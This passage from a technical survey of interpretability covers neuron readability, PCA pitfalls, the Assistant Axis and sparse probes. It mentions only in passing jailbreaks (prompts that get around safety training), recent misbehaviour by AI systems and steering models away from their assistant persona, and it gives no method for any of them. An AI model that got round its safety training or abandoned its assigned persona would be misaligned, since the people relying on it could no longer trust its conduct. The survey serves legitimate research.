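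inneratom-ai also ran the test on 23 open models, of which 17 were dense, meaning that every neuron processes every token. The researchers fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in the other dense families too:

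| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

For someone who wants to read everything a model does, the number of neurons it uses matters more than the fraction. Reading descriptions of about 286,000 neurons at ten seconds each would take 33 days without a break, and would cover only one token. Larger models may use more neurons because they do more work on each token, so the increase doesn't mean that their individual neurons are less clear. A researcher with a specific question also doesn't need to read every neuron, as the small circuit for verb agreement shows. But the results are evidence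 against the idea that larger models will become easy to read in full because they use a smaller fraction of their neurons.

In mixture-of-experts models, neurons in the experts tend to look selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that these neurons are much less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and describes the router as a filter that limits which tokens an expert receives. This filter could make a neuron look more specific than it is. For example, if a neuron responds to past-tense verbs in any language but the router sends its expert only French text, a researcher who lists the neuron's top passages will conclude that it detects French past-tense verbs.

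inneratom-ai tested for this effect in two mixture-of-experts models by grouping the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent cleanness came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the effect there could be smaller.

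Even if the neuron isn't selective on its own, "French past-tense verbs" would correctly describe what it does in practice, because it never processes anything else. The explanation would just have to include the router, which selects the tokens that reach the neuron. This matters more for dense models, which have no router to sort their tokens. Clean neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are therefore weak evidence that neurons in dense models are clean too.

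### What the descriptions capture

Tigges and colleagues also examined what the remaining activations do by tracing, in different contexts, which earlier neurons drive each neuron they studied and which later neurons use its output. They grouped the results into "modes", each a distinct role in the computation. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. This is a better way to count roles than judging whether passages look alike, since a neuron can serve the same purpose in dissimilar passages.

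AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. These descriptions were 95% accurate at detecting when the neurons fired, and using them undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablation. In a third test, which is harder to pass with a vague description than detection against random text, a model was given a neuron's description and had to write text that would activate it. The text it wrote activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

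The descriptions work best for strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 4B, a dense model. They measured how well a judge could tell apart passages that activate different units. Neurons did about as well as features from a learned dictionary when they used only the passages with the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they sampled passages from the full range.

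The weaker activations' lack of a clear meaning is a problem only if the model needs those activations, and it does need some of them. In the pruning tests, models need 8% to 38% of activations, far more than the few at the very top of each neuron's range. Some activations are therefore strong enough to affect the output but too weak to appear in a list of top examples. The case for neurons would be much stronger if descriptions were also accurate for these activations.

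The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one of the original reasons for studying a model's internals was to understand unexpected behaviour, which is most likely on unusual inputs. The post recommends testing explanations on gibberish, random patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). It also proposes that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. A "Texas" neuron that activates on a question about Dallas doesn't meet this standard by itself, but it would be informative if the prompt had nothing to do with Texas. The post contains no experiments, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that explanations fail on these inputs.

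Goodfire, where Tigges and colleagues work, also has a commercial interest in concluding that neural networks are readable, since it sells products based on its research to users of language models and in the life sciences. That is a reason to want replications, though some of the support comes from Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford, and from Shone and Dunlap, who did their research at Anthropic.

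### Comparison with learned dictionaries

Substantial older evidence favors learned dictionaries over neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, compared random samples of 100 SAE features and 100 MLP neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. For 82% of the features, no neuron's activations had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's, so most features were not copies of individual neurons.

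Shabalin and Piotrowski found much more overlap in transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both closely match those of the same neuron. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model they tested, only 5.9% of features were neuron features, but these accounted for 57.9% of all feature activations. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%.

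These results conflict less than they seem to, because most entries in a dictionary can be unlike any neuron even when the entries with the most effect are essentially single neurons. The studies also used different kinds of dictionary. The SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* was trained on the residual stream, which collects the output of every earlier layer, so there was less reason to expect its features to match individual neurons.

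When Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders from different training runs, the neuron features tended to reappear, while the other features varied much more. This suggests that some of the other features depend on chance in the transcoders' training and not on the model being studied. But the other features cover many recognisable concepts, and early layers have few neuron features.

Dictionaries have the clearest advantage over neurons on rare, specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the best transcoder feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases, then looked at the passage that activated each most strongly. The passage contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and close to 0% of the neurons. Neurons did better in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, where they matched 20.1% of the phrases. This model has many more neurons, which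 may leave room for more specialised ones.

Keeping only the strongest neuron activations in Gemma 3 4B badly damaged the model's predictions, so Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one linear map, which multiplies the pruned output by a matrix, to correct the damage. With this correction, the predictions were closer to the original model's than when transcoders replaced the MLPs, even though the transcoders rebuilt the layers' outputs more accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to make little difference to the model's behaviour. The result also suggests that inneratom-ai's counts, which allow no such correction, may overstate how many neurons a model needs. But the matrix is itself a trained component that researchers would have to explain.

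Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, provide some of the best evidence that a neuron in an ordinary model can still respond to many unrelated things. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active on any token. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of the neurons and used them to predict which new passages would activate each one. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% of the time for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

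They then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, so compression can produce heavy mixing in a very simple model of real language. But language models don't normally learn by imitating a much more specialised layer, and the experiment used plain ReLU neurons.

Descriptions predicted activations with 60.5% accuracy in this dense model and 95% in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The models differ in size and architecture, and the descriptions came from a single reading of top passages for one model and from agents running experiments for the other. The passages also covered different ranges of activation strength. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap, and nobody has isolated their effects.

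### From readable neurons to complex behaviour

Even a perfect description of every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together. In 2020, Geva and colleagues compared the word that a whole MLP layer promoted most with the top word of each neuron in it. In at least 68% of cases, the layer combined hundreds of small contributions into a top word that differed from every neuron's.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons that do a job together. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated which five neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B most influenced the next token. They linked pairs of neurons that appeared together unusually often and used a clustering algorithm to find groups, or communities, of up to 128 neurons.

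They then tested the communities on new prompts. A community explains a layer's contribution if removing the community changes the prediction substantially, while removing the layer's other neurons changes it little. The test never removes a few neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts. It also requires that removing all the layer's neurons except those few damages the prediction, since otherwise any group would seem sufficient.

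One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The researchers measured changes in the prediction with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an". When the researchers instead kept those six and four of the always-important neurons, and removed the roughly 86,000 others in those layers, the median was 0.053.

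Removing any single neuron from that community made almost no difference. Testing one neuron at a time would have suggested that all six were unnecessary, even though the group is essential. This is a problem for explaining a model strictly neuron by neuron, and it helps explain Shone and Dunlap's finding that a fact usually survives changes to a few neurons. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron ruined the prediction.

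The communities explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Coverage fell to 3.3% when Shilov and colleagues required a single community to explain at least twelve layers. Even by the more lenient standard, about 90% of prompts had no explanation, and the rest were only partly explained.

The explained behaviours were also mostly simple. A language model sorted the communities into types. Common phrases such as "make up" accounted for 31.3% of the prompts that these communities explained, suppressing particular words for 19.6%, and retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, for 2.9%. The labels are rough, but they provide little evidence that the method explained the kind of reasoning people most want to understand.

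Better methods could raise coverage. Shilov and colleagues examined neurons only at the last token of each prompt, so they missed any computation spread over several positions. Their algorithm also put each neuron in only one community per run, though they ran it at six levels of detail and pooled the results. A prompt for which they found no explanation may therefore still have a simple one. Most of these researchers also work at Goodfire, and to their credit they report the low coverage plainly.

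The connections between neurons are another obstacle. When Arora and colleagues traced them for subject-verb agreement, one of the easiest behaviours to study, they needed about 100,000 connections to recover 80% of the model's performance. A person cannot hold that many connections in mind, even though they could read a list of 100 neurons in an afternoon. Clustering the neurons and having another model summarise the circuit may help, but the reader then has to trust the summary.

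Some researchers have turned to less ambitious goals. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate recent misbehaviour by AI systems, so the change is not simply a judgement that decomposition has failed.

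Neurons may be useful for detecting harmful text and steering a model even without a full explanation. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for their detectors using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions and the J-lens, with no training or labelled examples. Neurons chosen this way were usually worse at detection than trained classifiers, but adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the model about as well as methods that require training. This shows that the output vectors have usable meanings, although a neuron whose vector steers the model well when a researcher adds it may play little part in the same behaviour on ordinary text.

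## Do principal components pick out a model's concepts?

Even if individual neurons don't have clear meanings, other directions in a model's activation space might. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to look for them without labels. On ordinary text, its directions usually match a language model's concepts poorly, because PCA picks the directions along which activations vary most, and a feature's variance depends on much more than how the model uses it. PCA works better when researchers design the data so that the concept they care about causes most of the variance.

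### How PCA works

PCA starts with activations from many tokens, each a vector x with d entries. It centres them by subtracting the average vector μ from every x, then computes the covariance matrix:

C = average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ

The covariance matrix C is a d-by-d table whose diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate. The other entries show how strongly each pair of coordinates rises and falls together. For any direction v of length 1, the variance of the data along v is vᵀCv.

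The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C, which are the directions v that C scales without turning (Cv = λv). The eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. PCA sorts the eigenvectors from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, so the first component is the direction along which the data varies most. Each later component has the most variance of any direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. A component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

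PCA compresses data well, in that no other set of k directions can rebuild the centred data with a smaller squared error than the top k components. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, explain that PCA makes sense as a way to find features if a model has no more features than dimensions. PCA can't find them all if the model stores more features than dimensions in superposition.

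### Features that overlap

PCA can fail to find the feature directions even with two features in two dimensions. Suppose every activation is a(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8), where the strengths a and b vary independently, each with variance 1. The two feature directions are about 53 degrees apart. The covariance matrix has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. The first component is (0.89, 0.45), which is 26.6 degrees from both features.

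Projecting a centred activation onto the two components gives about 0.89(a + b) and 0.45(b − a), so the components measure the sum and the difference of the features, and neither isolates a single feature. If a stood for French text and b for text about food, the passages with the highest scores on the first component would be French recipes. A reader might conclude from them that the model has a direction for French cooking.

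PCA can also fail to recover perpendicular features. If two of them have equal variance, every direction in their plane has the same variance, so the axes PCA returns there depend on random variation in the sample.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, tested PCA on a case where they knew the right answer. They built a bank of 28 image filters that differed in the frequency, angle and phase of the edges they responded to. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, whether they kept three components or six. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are far from a bell curve and doesn't need them to be perpendicular, recovered all three. Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA failed because its axes have to be perpendicular, though they judged success by looking at pictures generated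 along each axis, which is somewhat subjective.

### Variance and importance

A feature that is on at strength s for a fraction p of tokens, and off otherwise, has a variance of p(1 − p)s². A feature with strength 10 that is on for one token in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.01. A feature with strength 1 that is on half the time has a variance of 0.25, 25 times as much. Because PCA ranks directions by variance, it ranks the common, weak feature far above the rare, strong one, even if the rare feature completely changes what the model writes whenever it is on.

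Features can explain very different amounts of variance even when they don't differ in frequency. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on lists of 32 binary inputs to output an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and its last step read out each with a simple linear function. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, while the hard one explained only about 5%.

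A plot of the top two components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard feature. The information about the hard feature was in later components, so a researcher with only this plot would think the network was doing something much simpler than it was.

Part of the gap came from the order in which the network learned the features. When Lampinen and colleagues trained it on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variance. Hard features can also be computed in several ways, which spreads their variance over more directions. The researchers found similar biases in transformers, where features that the model had to output earlier tended to take up more variance. These networks were small and their tasks artificial, but this let the researchers match how the features were used.

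One remedy is to rank directions by their effect on the output. Hänni and colleagues describe a version that Graziani and colleagues used on an image classifier. It multiplies the spread of the data along each direction by the output's average sensitivity to that direction. A direction with a spread of 10 and a sensitivity of 0.01 scores 0.1, while one with a spread of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5 scores 0.5. This improves the ranking but doesn't change the directions, so it wouldn't separate French from food in the earlier example.

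### A few enormous activations

In many language models, the first principal component mostly reflects a few extreme values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that at most four of the roughly 40,000 residual stream activations for a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B were massive. These massive activations have little to do with what the text says. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the residual stream vector at the affected token keeps almost the same direction whatever the input.

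Rare values can dominate the variance if they are large enough, because variance grows with the square of the strength. A direction with strength 1,000 on one token in 100 has a variance of 9,900. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in the middle layers of ten models, where the first component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. They then repeated the analysis without the first token of each text, where the massive activations often occur:

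| Model | First component's share, all tokens | Share without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Researchers often keep enough components to explain a large share of the variance, such as 95%. In GPT-2, a single component would meet that standard while mostly distinguishing the first token from the rest. Leaving out the first token fixes this in GPT-2 but hardly helps in Qwen-2.5-7B. It isn't reliable even in Llama-3.1-8B, where the first component's share of the variance fell only from 98% to 91% when Delisle and Tan ran the model without its usual start-of-text marker. The problem also depends on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the first component explained just 11% of the variance.

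*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) notes that setting just the largest few massive activations to zero makes a model collapse, and describes them as acting like constants that don't depend on the input. This is compatible with Elhage and colleagues' finding that rotating the residual stream does little harm, since a rotation spreads a large vector over more coordinates without shortening it. The first principal component can therefore be essential to the model and still carry almost no information about the text.

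Once the massive activations are removed, the remaining variance may have no dominant axis. In GPT-2 without the first token, no principal component explains more than 4% of the variance, so at least 24 components are needed to reach 95%.

### Comparison with learned dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared PCA with its main successor, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They took 150 directions of each of five kinds from the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a very small language model: SAE features, principal components, ICA components, the stream's own coordinates and random directions. To score how well each direction could be described, they had GPT-4 describe the passages that activated it most and GPT-3.5 predict its activations from that description.

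SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth, and by the last layer they were barely better. ICA was the best of the other methods. The test may be somewhat unfair to PCA, because a principal component usually has some positive or negative value on every token, and a few passages where its value is highest show only one end of its range. But this also makes the component harder to describe briefly.

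Cunningham and colleagues also tested interventions in Pythia-410M. They used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model again with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and copied the activations along selected directions into the original run. They needed fewer directions and smaller changes with SAE features than with principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the "Vanessa" sentence. A dictionary trained without the penalty for having many active features had no such advantage, so the advantage seems to come from sparsity.

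A full set of principal components reconstructs the activations exactly, while SAEs lose some information. In this experiment, the sparser dictionaries could not bring the predictions as close to the target as PCA could, even with many features. But SAEs reconstruct activations better when the number of directions per token is limited. Delisle and Tan allowed each method 64 directions per token and left the dominant first component out of the score. SAEs beat PCA even when PCA could choose a different 64 components for each token, though the SAEs still missed 12% to 33% of the remaining variance.

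### Simplified models on new data

A few principal components can reproduce a model's behaviour almost perfectly on familiar text but fail on new text. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets of 20 kinds, such as "[ { } ]". To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

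They studied the attention head that finds it. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to. The researchers used singular value decomposition, which is essentially PCA without the centring step, to reduce these vectors to their top few directions, and then ran the simplified model.

With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket arrangements that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. The top directions seemed to capture coarse information, such as whether a bracket's nesting depth was odd or even, but miss finer details that the original model needed on unfamiliar sequences.

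Simplified models also matched the original less closely on computer code in unfamiliar languages. Friedman and colleagues trained models on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. In one attention head that appeared to copy names from earlier in the code, they reduced the keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16. When the next character belonged to a repeated name that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified model agreed with it 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. Agreement was not clearly lower on Java code with deeper nesting than in training.

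They offer two explanations. The components came from familiar data, so they may leave out directions that vary only on new data. Some features may also vary little even on familiar data but matter a lot for generalisation, as Lampinen's results would suggest. Adding new kinds of data to the PCA would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second. Replacing the keys and queries with cluster averages caused a similar gap, so the problem isn't unique to PCA.

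### Waves from random data

PCA can also produce striking patterns from data that has no interesting structure. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what it does to a random walk, in which each point is the previous one plus a random step. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, and the walk is long, component k explains this share of the variance:

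6 / (π²k²)

The first component explains about 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Every step here is random, although people would normally infer from these numbers that a few important factors explain the data.

The shape of the walk is just as misleading. At step t of n, its position along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n), so it moves smoothly from one end of the first component to the other, and goes out and back along the second. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, and other pairs of components make more complicated loops.

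The waves appear because points close together in time are similar and points far apart are different. The largest difference is between the start and the end, so the first component separates those. The second component is perpendicular to the first and separates the middle from the two ends, which is the largest remaining difference.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, who were interested in plots of how a network's weights change during training, compared the theory with two real training runs, including one of a large image classifier. The variance was distributed across the principal components much as it would be for a random walk with a steady drift. In neuroscience, Shinn (2023) showed that PCA also produces waves from smooth signals and from shifted copies of a signal. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* and warn that very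 different datasets can have similar principal components.

Interpretability researchers could easily run into the same problem. Suppose someone averages a model's activations for each year from 1900 to 1999 and finds that the averages form an arc in the top two components. The arc might show only that neighbouring years have similar activations. Running PCA on a random walk of 100 steps would show how much of the pattern to expect by chance. If the random walk produced a similar arc, the model's arc would no longer be good evidence that the model has a meaningful representation of time, though it might still have one.

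### Where PCA has worked

The best case for principal components over neurons comes from an image classifier. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs. In one layer, explaining 80% of the variance took 42 principal components or 2,782 neurons. PCA was bound to need fewer, since its components are defined to explain as much variance as possible.

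Dey and colleagues' other tests are more informative. In one, they removed components and neurons in order of variance and measured the loss in accuracy. In most layers, removing the top components reduced accuracy more than removing the top neurons. This is partly because it removed more variance, but it does show that AlexNet relies on those directions. In a user study, people also found the most important components significantly easier to interpret than the most important neurons. This is good evidence that neurons aren't always the better choice, although AlexNet isn't a transformer and has a much narrower task than a language model.

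In language models, PCA has worked well on data built around a particular question. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how models represent the characters they can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. Each role had five prompts, and the models answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. The researchers discarded responses in which the model didn't take on the role, then averaged the activations for each role, separately for full and partial role-playing. They ran PCA on the resulting 377 to 463 vectors per model.

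In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles that resemble an AI assistant, such as reviewers and consultants. The roles' positions along it were similar across models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' default assistant character was close to one extreme of this component but nearer the middle of the other components. Lu and colleagues found a similar first component when they used 240 personality traits instead of roles, so it doesn't depend entirely on their list of roles.

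They then computed a direction more simply, by subtracting the average role vector from the average activation of the default assistant. This "assistant axis" was similar to the first component, with a cosine above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more willing to take on other identities, and pushing them further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Intervening with the first component worked about as well, so this direction has passed a causal test that nobody has run on many other principal components.

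The design of the data explains much of this success. Suppose the topic of a question contributes a variance of 9 to the activations and the role contributes 1. Across individual responses, topic would account for 90% of the variance and dominate the first component. But every role answers the same questions, so topic adds almost the same amount to each role's average and nearly disappears when PCA centres the data. Most of the remaining variance is due to the roles. The averages also include only response tokens, which leaves out the start of the text, where massive activations are most common.

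This approach requires researchers to decide in advance what kind of variation PCA can find. On ordinary conversations, the role components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. The later components were also harder to interpret and less consistent across models. Qwen's and Llama's third components were only moderately similar, and Gemma's was almost unrelated to either.

Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of averages to anyone repeating the work, because the first principal component may not match the assistant axis in another model. PCA was still useful for finding the axis, since nobody had to label the roles by how much they resembled an assistant. It gave the researchers a likely contrast, which they could then measure directly.

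## What does a successful sparse probe show?

A successful sparse probe shows that a few neurons carry enough information to predict a label on a particular dataset. It doesn't show that those neurons represent only the concept behind the label, or that the model uses them. Several checks can provide some of this missing evidence, but a probe can detect the label well even if it explains very little about the model.

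With PCA, researchers get directions first and then have to work out what they mean. With a probe, they start from the concept.

### How a sparse probe works

A linear probe takes a vector of activations x and computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

where p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. The vector w has one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels and leaves the language model itself unchanged. In a k-sparse probe, at most k of the weights can differ from zero. When k is 1, the probe is just a threshold on one neuron's activation.

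Choosing the neurons is harder than fitting the weights. A layer of 4,096 neurons contains about 8 million pairs and 11 billion triples, so trying every set of k neurons soon becomes impossible as k grows. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues compared several shortcuts in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). The simplest scores each neuron by how much its average activation differs between examples with and without the concept. A neuron that averages 2.1 on German passages and 0.3 on the rest scores 1.8. Taking the k highest scores can select several neurons that carry the same information, so another method trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, and repeats until only k are left. For small k, an exact algorithm can prove that no other set of the candidate neurons fits better.

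Whichever method they used, they then fitted a new logistic regression to the chosen neurons and tested it on new examples. Their main measure combines precision, the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of the concept's occurrences that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Testing a sparse probe on new examples is essential because the search covers so many neurons. Suppose 10,000 neurons each fire at random on half of all passages. With 20 labelled passages, about two of those neurons will match at least 18 of the labels by luck. On new passages, they will be right only about half the time.

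### What sparse probes found in 2023

Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for more than 100 concepts in ten categories, including human languages, programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people.

Gurnee and colleagues looked in the early layers for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "social security". Many single neurons separated a compound almost perfectly from text that contained only one of its two words. But on a much larger body of text, these neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, because each neuron fired on different unrelated phrases. The researchers interpreted this as superposition in a real language model. However, they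 computed the sum themselves, and it would take further evidence to show that a later layer computes anything like it.

The middle layers had neurons that seemed to track the context of a whole passage, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. One fired on the word "return" only when it appeared in Go code. These neurons also affected the models' predictions. In the smallest model, setting the French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, removing a French neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. A probe could find an excellent French neuron in both models, but the larger model depended on its neuron far less.

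Probes on larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average, though the trend varied by concept. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons, while parts of speech and compound words changed little. A one-neuron probe can also do worse on a larger model, because the larger model may split a concept among several neurons. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and words capitalized for emphasis in online posts.

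These models are small by current standards and don't use gated neurons, so the results are mostly of historical interest as a description of language models. But the problems with interpreting the results apply to any probe.

### The label comes from the researcher

A probe can only find a concept that somebody has labelled, and the other examples in the dataset partly determine which concept that is. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of probing for politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political will do well, because the dataset has no political terms that aren't names of people, such as "the Democratic Party". If the other examples are random words, a neuron that responds to any person will do well, because few random words are names.

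Averaging activations over a passage creates a similar ambiguity. A neuron that fires only on French nouns has a higher average on French passages than on English ones, so the probe could label it a French neuron.

The number of neurons a probe needs also doesn't reveal how the model stores a concept. Suppose one neuron responds to women, another to living people and a third to footballers. A probe for living female footballers would do badly with one neuron and well with three. This could look like superposition, although each neuron has a single clear meaning and the model is combining them. Some of the neurons that the researchers found when probing for types of athlete turned out to respond to a sport in general, not just its athletes, and the apparent hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

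### How rare concepts hide other meanings

Researchers often test a probe on data in which the concept is much more common than in ordinary text. This can make a neuron look far more specific than it is. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of the tokens that belong to a concept and on 1% of all others. In a million tokens, the results would be:

| | Half of tokens belong to the concept | One token in 1,000 belongs to it |
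|---|---|---|
| Concept tokens | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Concept tokens that activate the neuron | 475,000 | 950 |
| Other tokens that activate the neuron | 5,000 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 99% | 9% |

The neuron behaves identically in both columns, but in ordinary text about ten out of eleven activations have nothing to do with the concept.

Those other activations could all come from an unrelated meaning. Suppose the neuron also fires on every token of legal boilerplate, which makes up 1% of ordinary text. It then fires about ten times as often on legal text as on the concept researchers probed for. But a balanced test set with 1,000 concept tokens and 1,000 random others would include only about ten boilerplate tokens. The neuron would have an F1 of 0.97, and the researchers would probably dismiss the ten errors as noise.

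Running the model on a large amount of ordinary text and sorting everything that activates the neuron would expose the second meaning. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a neuron that had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, and found that titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, so the neuron had one meaning, broader than the label. The compound-word neurons also had excellent probe scores, but they did much worse on the same check.

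### When the probe does the work

A powerful enough probe can learn a task from almost any activations that identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns one of 45 grammatical tags to each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed in all contexts, so "dog" might always get the tag for adverbs. These tags have no linguistic meaning, and a probe can get them right only by memorising which tag goes with which word. They then defined

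selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, an older language model that isn't a transformer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but gave the probe much more capacity to memorise. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to ten raised selectivity to 16.6 and hardly reduced accuracy on the real task.

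Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to decode from it.

The method assumes that activations can't already contain the answers to a random task, so any success must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its own method scored 74% on a control task and looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection is reasonable because activations that clearly identify each word make any fixed table of words and tags fairly easy to read, even for a simple probe. Low selectivity therefore leaves open whether the model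 represents grammar, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes the same cautious view.

A good control also has to preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning help it recover the right answer when researchers transplant them. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, so their scores did not depend on position alone.

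Sparse probes are much less prone to this problem. A probe with one weight and one constant can't memorise thousands of words. But a small k doesn't help with badly chosen labels or rare second meanings.

### Random networks can pass too

Control tasks test what a probe can learn. Meloux and colleagues, in their "dead salmon" paper, tested what a model's training adds. They trained linear probes on BERT, an early transformer, and on 100 copies of it with random weights. They then computed

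p-value = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real model) / 101
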